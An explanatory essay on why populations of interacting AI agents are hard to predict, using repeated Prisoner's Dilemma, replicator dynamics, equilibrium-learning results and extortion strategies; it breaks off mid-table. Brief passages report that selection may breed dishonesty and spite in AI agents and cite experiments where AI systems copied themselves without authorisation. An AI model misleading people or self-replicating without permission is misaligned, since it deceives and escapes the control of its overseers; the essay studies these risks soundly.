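# Why the behaviour of many interacting AI agents is hard to predict: selection, repeated interaction and emergent strategies

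## Repeated games, selection and learning

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal people have given it. Agents increasingly trade, negotiate and divide up work with one another as well as with people. A group's behaviour depends on how each member responds to the others, and the members change as they learn or as developers replace them. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides the basic concepts for describing these interactions. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 to explain conflicts between animals, also describes how the mix of behaviours in a population shifts when successful behaviours spread.

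In both theories, an observer can know exactly what every agent wants and still be unable to predict what the group will do. The reasons can be seen even in a game with two players and two actions.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an agent. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Defecting changes neither payoff. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

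| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. If both players defect, they get 0 each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Any game with this ordering of payoffs is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

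In a repeated game, the same agents play many times and can react to earlier rounds. A strategy is a full rule for what to do after every possible history of play, and there are infinitely many such rules. Much of the theory therefore works with memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the last round. With two actions per player, that round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating describe the whole strategy, apart from its opening move. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2018), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, single out four of these strategies as especially important.

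| Strategy | After both cooperated | After I cooperated, other defected | After I defected, other cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tit-for-tat player copies the other player's last move. A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats its own last move if that move earned 2 or 3, and switches if it earned −1 or 0.

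The difference between these two strategies matters most when a player makes a mistake. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. They then alternate between earning 3 and −1, an average of 1 each, until another mistake breaks the pattern. Two win-stay-lose-shift players recover quickly. The one who earned 3 from the accident defects again, and the one who earned −1 switches to defection. Both then get 0, so both switch back to cooperation. But a win-stay-lose-shift player who accidentally defects against someone who always cooperates earns 3, and so keeps defecting.

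### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. In the single-round game, mutual defection is the only one. The repeated game has many, and some are cooperative. Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat, make no mistakes and don't know which round will be the last. Each averages 2 per round. A player who switches to always defecting earns 3 once and 0 in every later round, and one who alternates between the two moves averages 1. No strategy averages more than 2 against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat against itself is a Nash equilibrium. Win-stay-lose-shift against itself is also one, since a permanent defector playing against it alternates between 3 and 0 and so averages 1.5. Hilbe and colleagues give the general condition for this, which is that the benefit of cooperation must be more than twice its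 cost. Here it is three times the cost.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium considers one agent deviating while the others keep their strategies. Evolutionary theory considers a whole population that a few users of another strategy enter, where they sometimes meet each other. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, selection prevents any rare alternative from spreading. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard formal test. The common strategy must either earn strictly more against itself than the newcomer earns against it, or tie on that score and earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. Every strategy that passes is a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it, but many Nash equilibria fail the test.

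Tit-for-tat fails this test. If a few unconditional cooperators enter a population of tit-for-tat players, everyone cooperates and earns 2 a round, so the two strategies tie on both parts of the test. Selection favours neither, and the share of unconditional cooperators can rise by chance. In a ten-round game, a lone defector then earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit-for-tat player, while everyone else earns about 20. Once tit-for-tat falls below roughly 37% of the population, the defector does better than average and defection spreads. A population at a Nash equilibrium can therefore become vulnerable to defection through chance changes that leave everyone's payoff the same.

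### The replicator equation

Selection here means any process by which strategies with higher payoffs become more common, whether by reproduction, copying or replacement. The simplest model of it is one line of arithmetic. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes the selection step as

new share = old share × fitness of the strategy ÷ average fitness of the population,

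where fitness is the rate at which users of a strategy multiply. If the steps become very small, this turns into the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

in which xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ its payoff against the current population and f̄ the population's average payoff. A strategy grows when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse.

Suppose a population is half cooperators and half defectors, who meet at random and play the single-round game. A cooperator earns 2 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. A defector earns 3 half the time and 0 half the time, for an average of 1.5. If fitness is 1 plus the payoff, which keeps it from going negative, cooperators have an average fitness of 1.5, defectors 2.5, and the whole population 2. After one step, the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 2, or 37.5%.

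In the example, average fitness falls from 2 to 1.75, because there are now fewer cooperators for anyone to meet. Under a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which Harris derives in a discrete form, it would have risen to 2.125. The theorem shows that, without mutation, mean fitness rises at every step by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. But this holds only when each type has a fixed fitness, and in a game a type's fitness depends on who else is in the population. Selection can therefore make everyone worse off even though it favours whoever is doing best at each step.

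This is frequency dependence, which means that the worth of a strategy depends on how common the others are. It can also determine which strategy spreads through a population. For example, when tit-for-tat and always defect compete in ten-round games, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each and two defectors earn 0. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the defector gains 3. If tit-for-tat players make up a share x of the population, they average 21x − 1 and the defectors average 3x. The two averages are equal at x = 1/18, about 5.6%, so tit-for-tat does better above that share and always defect does better below it. With the same rule for fitness, a population that starts with 10% tit-for-tat has 15.2% after one step. One that starts with 5% has 4.6%, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

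The equation assumes an infinite population, perfect mixing and play without any element of chance, as Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014) note in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*. They show what these idealisations leave out with a game of rock-paper-scissors, using payoffs under which, according to the equation, an infinite population cycles between the three moves for ever. In a simulated population of 1,024 individuals, two of the three moves died out and did not come back. Which move survives in such a population is random.

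The replicator equation also applies without births and deaths. Garrido-Merchán sets out a result by the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, who studied a single agent that adjusts its own probabilities. After each round, the agent raises the probability of the action it has just taken, in proportion to the payoff that followed, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running game, a payoff of −1 therefore becomes 0 and a payoff of 3 becomes 1. If an agent with a step size of 0.1 has been defecting half the time, defecting and earning 3 raises its probability of defecting to 55%. Cooperating and earning 2 would instead raise its probability of cooperating to 53.75%, a slightly smaller increase. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the agent's probabilities follow the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time, just as the shares of a population do. This is why evolutionary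 results bear on machine learning.

### How AI agents change

An AI agent's behaviour can change in three ways, at very different speeds. Training by gradient descent adjusts a model's numerical parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that improves its score. When several agents train together, each adjustment to one changes the payoffs the others are learning from. After training, an agent can still adapt within a conversation, because a language model's next output depends on everything in its context, including what the other party has just done. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the change can outlast the conversation. Finally, developers and users replace agents when they switch models, copy a set of instructions that worked, or stop paying for a product that lost them money.

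Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. They consider gradient descent the most salient pressure on today's most powerful systems. They compare it to the development of a single organism, and compare natural selection to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. They regard the intensity of selection, meaning how quickly these people adopt or discard an agent, as crucial for predicting outcomes.

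Hammond and colleagues worry that these pressures may favour traits other than competence. An agent can acquire dispositions, such as a readiness to retaliate or mislead, that are largely independent of its assigned goal but still shape how it pursues that goal. They think it plausible that competition bred aggression, spite and dishonesty in humans and could do so in machines, particularly where developers select systems for doing better than their rivals rather than simply for doing well. The running game supports this last point. Over ten rounds, a defector always beats a tit-for-tat player by 3 to −1, and a tit-for-tat player never finishes ahead of its partner. A developer who keeps the winner of each pairing will therefore end up with defectors, even in a population where tit-for-tat has the higher average payoff. This result follows from the game's payoffs, but evidence about deployed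 systems is thinner. Hammond and colleagues say there has been little study of how pressures specific to multi-agent settings select for worrying traits.

The comparison with biology holds as far as the replicator equation requires: there are variants, they are copied with their behaviour largely intact, and some are copied more than others. New variants arise differently, though. As Harris points out, biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system that designs its successor may produce something with little resemblance to itself after one generation. He therefore models AI evolution as a one-way walk through an endlessly branching tree of possible programs, in which people control how much computing power each program's descendants receive. In this model, mean fitness need not rise, and can sink towards zero, unless further assumptions hold. For example,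 it is enough that fitness is bounded and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. Harris leaves out communication between AI systems and any adaptation of one system to another, so his model does not include frequency dependence, the main source of trouble in games.

An AI agent can also pass its notes or updated parameters intact to its successors, whereas what an animal learns is lost when it dies unless it has taught it to others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three mechanisms of adaptation after a change in the environment. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so the time needed no longer depends on how rare the best behaviour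 was at the start. Under what they call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This is the fastest of the three, provided that learning works well enough, but if the test measures the wrong thing, generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. Their environment is a coin with fixed odds, so the best behaviour stays the same while the population adapts. When agents react to each other, the best behaviour changes as the others adapt, and it changes faster when they all adapt faster.

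Scholars disagree about whether people control this process. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they do, because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage, which makes the process domestication, like that of dogs or wheat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders of a complex system can judge it only by its outward behaviour and will tend to miss rare catastrophic failures. They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but concede that this behaviour was not a product of evolution. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how near it is.

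Boudry seems right about present practice, but controlling each agent does not give developers control over the population. A developer picks the version that performs best against current rivals. Other developers do the same, and their combined choices change the mix of agents that each version will then face.

### Final states, paths and kinds of strategy

Someone predicting how such a population will behave may want to know where it will end up, how it will get there, or what kinds of strategy will appear along the way.

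Theory is most useful for predicting the final state. A fixed point is a state that the dynamics do not leave once they reach it. *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, a game-theoretic introduction, states that every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of the replicator dynamics and every stable fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, but that the dynamics may never converge. If a strategy is evolutionarily stable, the population also returns to it after any small enough disturbance. When tit-for-tat and always defect are the only strategies in the ten-round game, there are two stable final states, one in which everyone plays tit-for-tat and one in which everyone always defects. Which one the population reaches depends on the starting share of each strategy.

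Populations heading for the same final state can take different paths to it. Populations that start with 10% and 6% tit-for-tat both move towards universal tit-for-tat, but the first passes 90% after five steps and the second after eight. In the first two steps, the second population's share of tit-for-tat rises only from 6% to about 7%, so an observer could easily conclude that nothing was happening. The wait grows without limit as the starting share approaches 5.6%. For AI agents, the path may matter more than the final state, because developers may well replace the agents or change the task before the population reaches it.

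The hardest thing to predict is which kinds of strategy will appear. The replicator equation cannot help, since it only redistributes shares among strategies that are already present, and a share of zero stays at zero. Leaving a strategy out of the model can make a prediction wrong. Suppose that a population contains only always defect and win-stay-lose-shift. A win-stay-lose-shift player cooperates with a defector every second round and loses 1 each time, so it earns −5 over ten rounds while the defector earns 15. On average, win-stay-lose-shift does well enough to grow only if it already makes up more than half the population. Hilbe and colleagues likewise found, in a model with finite populations and occasional mutation, that a population with just these two strategies could stay trapped in defection for a considerable time. Adding tit-for-tat allowed the population to escape. Tit-for-tat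 can gain ground among defectors by drift, and once defectors are rare, win-stay-lose-shift replaces tit-for-tat. An analyst who had left out tit-for-tat would have predicted lasting defection.

In that model a person drew up the list of strategies, but the number of possible strategies grows quickly with memory. There are 16 strategies that never randomise if players remember one round, and 65,536 if they remember two. Adami and colleagues stress that only a tiny subset of the possible strategies ever coexists, that new ones arise as variations on those already present, and that those which die out are unlikely to return. They propose simulating every individual to see which strategies the population produces. This turns up strategies nobody had thought to list, but the next run may turn up different ones.

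## Why knowing the payoffs does not settle the outcome

The usual way to predict behaviour from payoffs is to find the game's Nash equilibrium and expect the agents to play it. This works if the game has exactly one equilibrium, the agents can reach it, and they stay there once they do.

Only the existence of an equilibrium can be taken for granted. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may choose at random. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose each move with probability one third. Nash's theorem does not directly cover games repeated indefinitely, because they have infinitely many strategies. But the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma still has an equilibrium in which both players always defect, since that is the best reply to someone who always defects.

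### Too many equilibria

Suppose that after each round there is a fixed probability δ of another, so that players expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 3 immediately and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3. An average of one and a half rounds is therefore enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, for any δ.

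Many other equilibria lie between these two, and some favour one player. For example, both players might cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Ann defects and Bob cooperates. Ann then averages 2.5 a round and Bob 0.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, Bob does better by keeping to it as long as the chance of another round is at least about 77%. He would prefer a fairer pattern, but he can't get one by changing only his own strategy.

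The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2018 study of evolution in repeated games, gives the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. If the chance of another round is high enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as both players get at least what mutual defection would give them. In the running example, a player's average payoff can be anywhere from −1 to 3, and assuming equilibrium narrows this range only to between 0 and about 2.67.

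A known final round removes this freedom. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, the threat of retaliation cannot deter defection in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is one of the few cases in which the payoffs fix the outcome, although it assumes that the players can count the rounds. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the argument can fail for agents with too little memory to recognise the last round.

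When a game has several equilibria, agents can also play strategies from different ones and so not be in equilibrium together. Suppose one developer builds an agent that cooperates until betrayed, and another builds one that always defects. Each strategy is sensible if the other agent uses it too. When these two agents meet, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3 in the first round, and neither gets anything after that. With ten expected rounds, two agents of the first kind would have earned 20 each on average.

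### Reaching an equilibrium

Economists have often replied to such difficulties that players will eventually reach an equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that after more than seventy years nobody has found a rule for adjusting strategies that is easy to compute at each step and leads to an equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

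Knowing the payoffs does not settle the outcome partly because equilibria can be hard to compute. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the proof to games with only two players. Solving a problem in this class is like walking through a building in which every room has at most one way in and one way out. The walk starts in a room with only a way out, so it must end in a room with only a way in. But the number of rooms grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a method of finding such a room that is always much faster than walking.

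Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can find an equilibrium in every game. If they are right, a market full of learning agents cannot reach one quickly in every game either, nor can any other process that a computer could simulate efficiently. But the proof concerns the worst cases. Equilibria are easy to find in some games, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the proof does not rule out agents reaching an equilibrium slowly in the harder ones.

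Lack of information is another obstacle, identified by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2003. They studied uncoupled dynamics, in which each player adjusts its behaviour knowing only its own payoffs. Agents from competing developers will often be in this position. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) explains that uncoupled dynamics can fail to converge to equilibrium even in games that have only one, and that the proof depends heavily on the players' ignorance of one another's payoffs. The proof also depends on the absence of randomness. Hart and Mas-Colell later found an uncoupled rule with random moves that does reach approximate equilibria (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*).

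Milionis and colleagues dropped the assumption of ignorance. They considered all deterministic rules that move players continuously from their current mix of actions to a new one, and imposed two main conditions. Players must stay at any Nash equilibrium they reach, and everywhere else some quantity must keep falling, as height does when a ball rolls into a valley. They found a two-player game, with three actions each, in which no such rule brings the players to equilibrium from every starting point.

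The proof depends on the shape of the set of equilibria, which in this game is a closed loop. The set of all the players' possible mixed strategies is solid, with no hole in it. If play converged to the loop from every starting point, the motion would squeeze the whole solid into a thin ring around the loop. A continuous motion cannot open a hole in a solid, so play must fail to converge to equilibrium from at least some starting points.

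The theorem has limits. The loop exists only because the payoffs contain exact ties, and a slight change to the payoffs can break it. Game theorists call such games degenerate, and almost all games with randomly drawn payoffs have no such ties. For every game without them, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that reaches equilibrium by picking one in advance and moving directly towards it. However, someone must first find that equilibrium, which can be intractable. Players can also get around the theorem by repeatedly jumping to random points, which will eventually bring them arbitrarily close to an equilibrium but may take exponentially long.

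Settling for an approximate equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a fixed amount by switching strategies, doesn't always help. In the 2022 version of their paper, Milionis and colleagues found a family of games in which no rule of this type converges even to an approximate equilibrium. The family is broad enough that a randomly drawn game could belong to it. Their method works when the fixed amount is up to about 9% of the range of payoffs. But the result depends on the stronger assumption that players stop changing strategies at every approximate equilibrium.

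Repeated games have many ties, so it is also less reassuring that ties are rare among random games. For example, tit-for-tat and always cooperate earn the same against each other, whatever the payoffs in a single round, because two such players always cooperate. These ties don't make the theorem apply to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since its proof requires a loop of equilibria, but such ties matter a great deal for whether a population stays at an equilibrium.

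Biggar and colleagues suspect that the deeper obstacle is computational. They describe two families of rules that converge in every two-player game without ties, and prove that computing even a single step of either is intractable under standard assumptions. They conjecture that the same is true of any rule that always converges. This doesn't follow directly from the hardness of finding equilibria, because each step of a rule could be easy to compute while the rule still needed exponentially many steps. The conjecture remains open, and they give a formal argument that the most common method of proof is unlikely to settle it.

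All these results concern rules that would have to work in every game. Finding a rule that works in most games is easier, and sometimes possible. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers equilibria in which no player randomises. With three or more players, apart from some of the smallest three-player games, no simple rule of adjustment reaches such an equilibrium in every game that has one. But when there are many players and each has few actions, one simple rule does so in all but an exponentially small fraction of those games. Biggar and colleagues also list special classes of games in which convergence results are known. These include two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and potential games, in which a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. An analyst who knows that the agents are playing a game of this kind, and that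 they learn by a suitable rule, has good reason to expect an equilibrium. Without that knowledge, the analyst can only hypothesise that the agents will reach one.

### Leaving an equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching strategy alone, but an agent may be able to switch without losing anything. This is how unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players. With ten expected rounds, a lone defector does better than everyone else once unconditional cooperators make up more than 17/27 (about 63%) of the population.

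Longer interactions barely raise this threshold. With a hundred expected rounds it is 66%, and it never passes two thirds, because a defector earns 3 a round from unconditional cooperators for as long as the game lasts. A larger population doesn't remove the danger either. If chance alone decides who spreads, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator reach 63% of a population of 100 in about one case in 63, and 63% of a population of 1,000 in about one in 630. But if the mutation rate per individual is the same in both populations, the larger one also produces ten times as many of these mutants.

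Other strategies that never randomise are also vulnerable to such drift. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no such strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the future matters enough. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with finding as early as 1984 that there is no evolutionarily stable strategy.

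Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument depends on several rare strategies being present at once. One such strategy, suspicious tit-for-tat, defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An ordinary tit-for-tat player who meets it gets stuck in alternating retaliation and earns about 9 over ten expected rounds. A more forgiving player, who retaliates only after two defections in a row, ignores the opening defection and earns 17. Tit-for-tat and the forgiving strategy earn the same against each other, so the forgiving strategy can spread if mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious tit-for-tat players.

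*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) extends this instability from single examples to every equilibrium, provided that the chance of another round is large enough and individual interests conflict with collective ones. Some neutral mutant, which does exactly as well as the residents, can always drift into the population and give a second mutant an advantage. The paper calls these routes stepping-stone paths.

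Such paths also lead out of defection. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example that starts with a population of defectors. Suspicious tit-for-tat is neutral there because it meets no cooperation to copy. Once suspicious players have drifted in, a third strategy, which cooperates for two rounds and then copies the other player, can establish lasting cooperation with them. In the running game with ten expected rounds, this third strategy earns 17 against a suspicious player and loses 1.9 against a defector, so it can invade once suspicious players make up about 10% of the population.

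The same study tested the theory by simulation, using the payoffs of the running game with 1 added to each. It represented strategies as small machines with internal states, a move for each state and rules for changing state after the other player's move. Mutation could add, delete or alter states, so there was no limit on how complicated a strategy could become. Populations of 512 and 1,024 started with only defectors, played four rounds on average, and moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. The study concludes that greater cognitive sophistication doesn't remove the instability, and that the way agents explore new strategies matters more for how much they cooperate.

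A good objection to the argument from drift is that the ties behind it may disappear if agents make mistakes. Two strategies tie when they differ only in situations that never arise, and mistakes make those situations arise. After a mistaken defection, a win-stay-lose-shift player keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator, so the two no longer earn the same. Hilbe and colleagues found that in games with payoffs like these, win-stay-lose-shift is a strict equilibrium among the strategies they compared, meaning that each of the others does worse against it than it does against itself. But mistakes don't guarantee stability in a larger set of strategies. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations, which included mistakes and allowed memories of up to five moves, still produced cycles over as many as 90,000 generations.

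A penalty for complexity breaks ties in another way. Unlike an unconditional strategy, tit-for-tat has to keep track of the other player. If this lowers its payoff by 0.5 per game, tit-for-tat players earn 19.5 among themselves and an unconditional cooperator who joins them earns 20. Selection then actively favours the unconditional cooperators, and always defect is the only one of the three strategies that is in equilibrium with itself.

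*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies such a population when it is finite and mutations are occasional. The population cycles from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperate and back to always defect. Under some conditions it spends nearly all its time at tit-for-tat, so an analyst who predicted always defect, the only equilibrium among the pure strategies, would be wrong most of the time.

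*In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) shows, in contrast, that small payoff penalties for complexity protect defection when many more strategies are possible. Always defect then has a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share of the population that any newcomer must exceed before selection favours it. None of the more cooperative equilibria can withstand stepping-stone invasions. The two results are compatible because the barrier only prevents newcomers from spreading by selection, and in a small population their share can rise above it by chance.

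### Forecasting how often each strategy appears

An analyst who can't predict what the population will be doing on a given day can still predict how often it will cooperate in the long run, provided mutation can always reintroduce every strategy. The population then never gets stuck for good, and the effect of its starting point fades. The fraction of time it spends with each strategy settles to fixed values, known as the stationary distribution.

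The calculation is simplest when mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population then almost always consists of a single strategy. For each pair of strategies, the analyst calculates how likely a single mutant using one is to take over a population using the other. The analyst then uses these probabilities to calculate how much of the time the population spends with each strategy.

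*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) simulates a population of 20 with the running game's payoffs, again with 1 added to each. The following probabilities assume the same population size and strength of selection, ten expected rounds and very rare mutation. One tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors 14% of the time. One unconditional cooperator takes over a population of tit-for-tat players 5% of the time, purely by chance, and tit-for-tat can return in the same way. One defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators 69% of the time. The reverses of the other two steps almost never happen, so the population follows the same cycle as before. If mutants are equally likely to use either of the other two strategies, the long-run shares are those in the first row of the table.

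| Model | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten expected rounds | 72% | 24% | 5% |
| Ten expected rounds, no unconditional cooperators | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | – |
| Two expected rounds | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

This forecast is more informative than a list of equilibria. Tit-for-tat and always defect are both equilibria whether the players expect ten rounds or two, because the chance of another round is above 1/3 either way. But the forecast changes from mostly cooperation with ten expected rounds to almost constant defection with two.

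The second row shows how much the forecast depends on the list of strategies. Unconditional cooperators are in place only 5% of the time, but leaving them out cuts the forecast share of defection from 24% to nearly nothing, because defectors then have almost no way to return. García and Traulsen warn that rare strategies can matter in this way. They also object that the three-strategy model includes two cooperative strategies and only one that defects. When they included every strategy that reacts to the other player's last move, the model predicted somewhat less cooperation. They recommend including all strategies of equal complexity instead of choosing them by hand, but note that the details of commercial AI agents are unlikely to become fully transparent. Without those details, an outside observer would have to guess which strategies to include.

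Mutation must also be rare for this calculation to work. Adami and colleagues put the limit at roughly one divided by the square of the population size, which for 1,000 individuals is one mutation per million births. Above that rate, several new strategies compete at once, and the probabilities for pairs no longer describe what happens. If mutation keeps producing strategies that the calculation did not include, there is no fixed set of states to use. The mutation rate can also change the result. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) let the probabilities in a strategy evolve as genes do, and found a transition between cooperative and defecting populations that depended on the mutation rate, the replacement rate and memory length.

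Finally, a long-run average is useful only if the system runs for long enough. In the ten-round model, if one birth in a thousand produces a mutant, a population of tit-for-tat players lasts 40,000 births on average before another strategy takes over. Each of the 20 players is replaced about 2,000 times in that time. If developers replaced every agent once a month, 2,000 replacements would take more than 160 years, and the starting point would matter far more than the stationary distribution. If agents revised their strategies a thousand times a day, 2,000 revisions would take two days.

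Researchers have applied the same idea to the evaluation of AI agents. *α-Rank*, a method published in 2019, ranks agents by how much time an evolving population would spend with each. In one of its examples, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The populations spend half their time on each option and almost never choose different ones. The method correctly forecasts these averages, but it doesn't predict which option a particular pair of populations will be using.

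### Axelrod's tournaments as a forecast

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod made the best-known early attempt to predict which strategies would succeed in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He invited researchers to submit programs and had each play all the others in games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won, and won again in a second tournament whose entrants knew the results of the first. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* lists four principles behind its success: avoid envy, be nice, reciprocate and keep things simple. If these principles apply generally, strategies like tit-for-tat should do best in other populations too.

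Axelrod tested this in a simulation published in 1987. Each strategy remembered three rounds and consisted of 70 yes-or-no instructions, which allows 2⁷⁰ strategies. Populations of 20 evolved for between 50 and 150 generations. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that strategies resembling tit-for-tat often became common, which supported the forecast. But cooperation also sometimes collapsed into defection and recovered when reciprocating strategies returned. Later theory explained these cycles, which appeared even in such short runs.

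A much larger contest gave a less favourable result. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament with 204 strategies, in which mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round. Tit-for-tat came 69th, averaging 2.64, and win-stay-lose-shift came 88th. The winner averaged 2.94. It was one of several leading strategies that had been trained automatically to score highly, most of which used more information than the last round. They cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones, in some cases by something close to extortion, which means holding the other player to a fixed, smaller share of the gains.

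The advice to keep things simple therefore did badly, while the advice against envy held up better. Always defect outscored its opponent in 93% of its matches but finished 203rd because it earned little in most of them. Tit-for-tat never outscored an opponent, yet it finished ahead of about two thirds of the field. The scoring rule also mattered in Axelrod's original tournament. García and Traulsen point out that the same entrants and payoffs would have produced a different winner if he had rewarded individual victories.

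## Extortion in repeated games and how selection treats it

Some of the leading strategies in the 204-strategy tournament came close to extorting weak opponents. A true extortion strategy guarantees its user a fixed multiple of the other player's gain over mutual defection. If π₁ is the extortioner's average payoff per round, π₂ the other player's, and P the payoff when both defect, then

π₁ − P = χ (π₂ − P),

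where χ is the extortion factor, a number greater than 1. In the running game P is 0, so an extortioner with a factor of 3 earns three times as much as the other player.

The extortioner can achieve this by cooperating with probability 0.6 after the other player cooperates and always defecting after the other player defects. If the other player cooperates in a fraction y of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 0.6y. The extortioner then receives 3y and loses 0.6y, which leaves 2.4y, while the other player receives 1.8y and loses y, which leaves 0.8y. The payoffs are therefore 2.4 and 0.8 if the other player always cooperates, and 1.2 and 0.4 if the other player cooperates half the time.

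In plain exploitation, one player always defects and earns 3y, while the other loses y. Each act of cooperation makes the victim poorer, so a victim who learns from experience will stop cooperating. An extortioner leaves its victim a small profit on each act of cooperation, which gives the victim a reason to continue.

Extortion in this sense also differs from an announced threat, which works only if the other party understands and believes it. An extortion strategy needs no message and can work even if the victim never notices it, as long as the victim learns which moves raise its own payoff. The extortioner also loses nothing in the round in which it punishes, because withholding cooperation makes its payoff 1 higher than cooperating would.

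### Zero-determinant strategies

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that extortion strategies belong to a larger family. With a zero-determinant strategy, one player can impose a linear relation on the two average payoffs,

απ₁ + βπ₂ + γ = 0,

whatever the other player does. The name comes from their proof, in which a determinant, a number calculated from a square table of probabilities and payoffs, becomes zero.

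Press found the family by accident, as he recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the paper. His program to search for evolutionarily stable memory-one strategies kept crashing, and the strategies that crashed it all lay on a single plane. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own payoff, which is false against these strategies.

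Hilbe and colleagues prove the linear relation briefly, without determinants, by tracking how the player's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. A memory-one strategy is zero-determinant if, after every outcome, this change equals α times the player's own payoff in that round, plus β times the other player's payoff, plus γ. For the extortioner above, α is 0.1, β is −0.3 and γ is 0.

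| Last round (extortioner, other) | Payoffs | 0.1 × own − 0.3 × other | Extortioner's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | −0.4 | falls from 1 to 0.6 |
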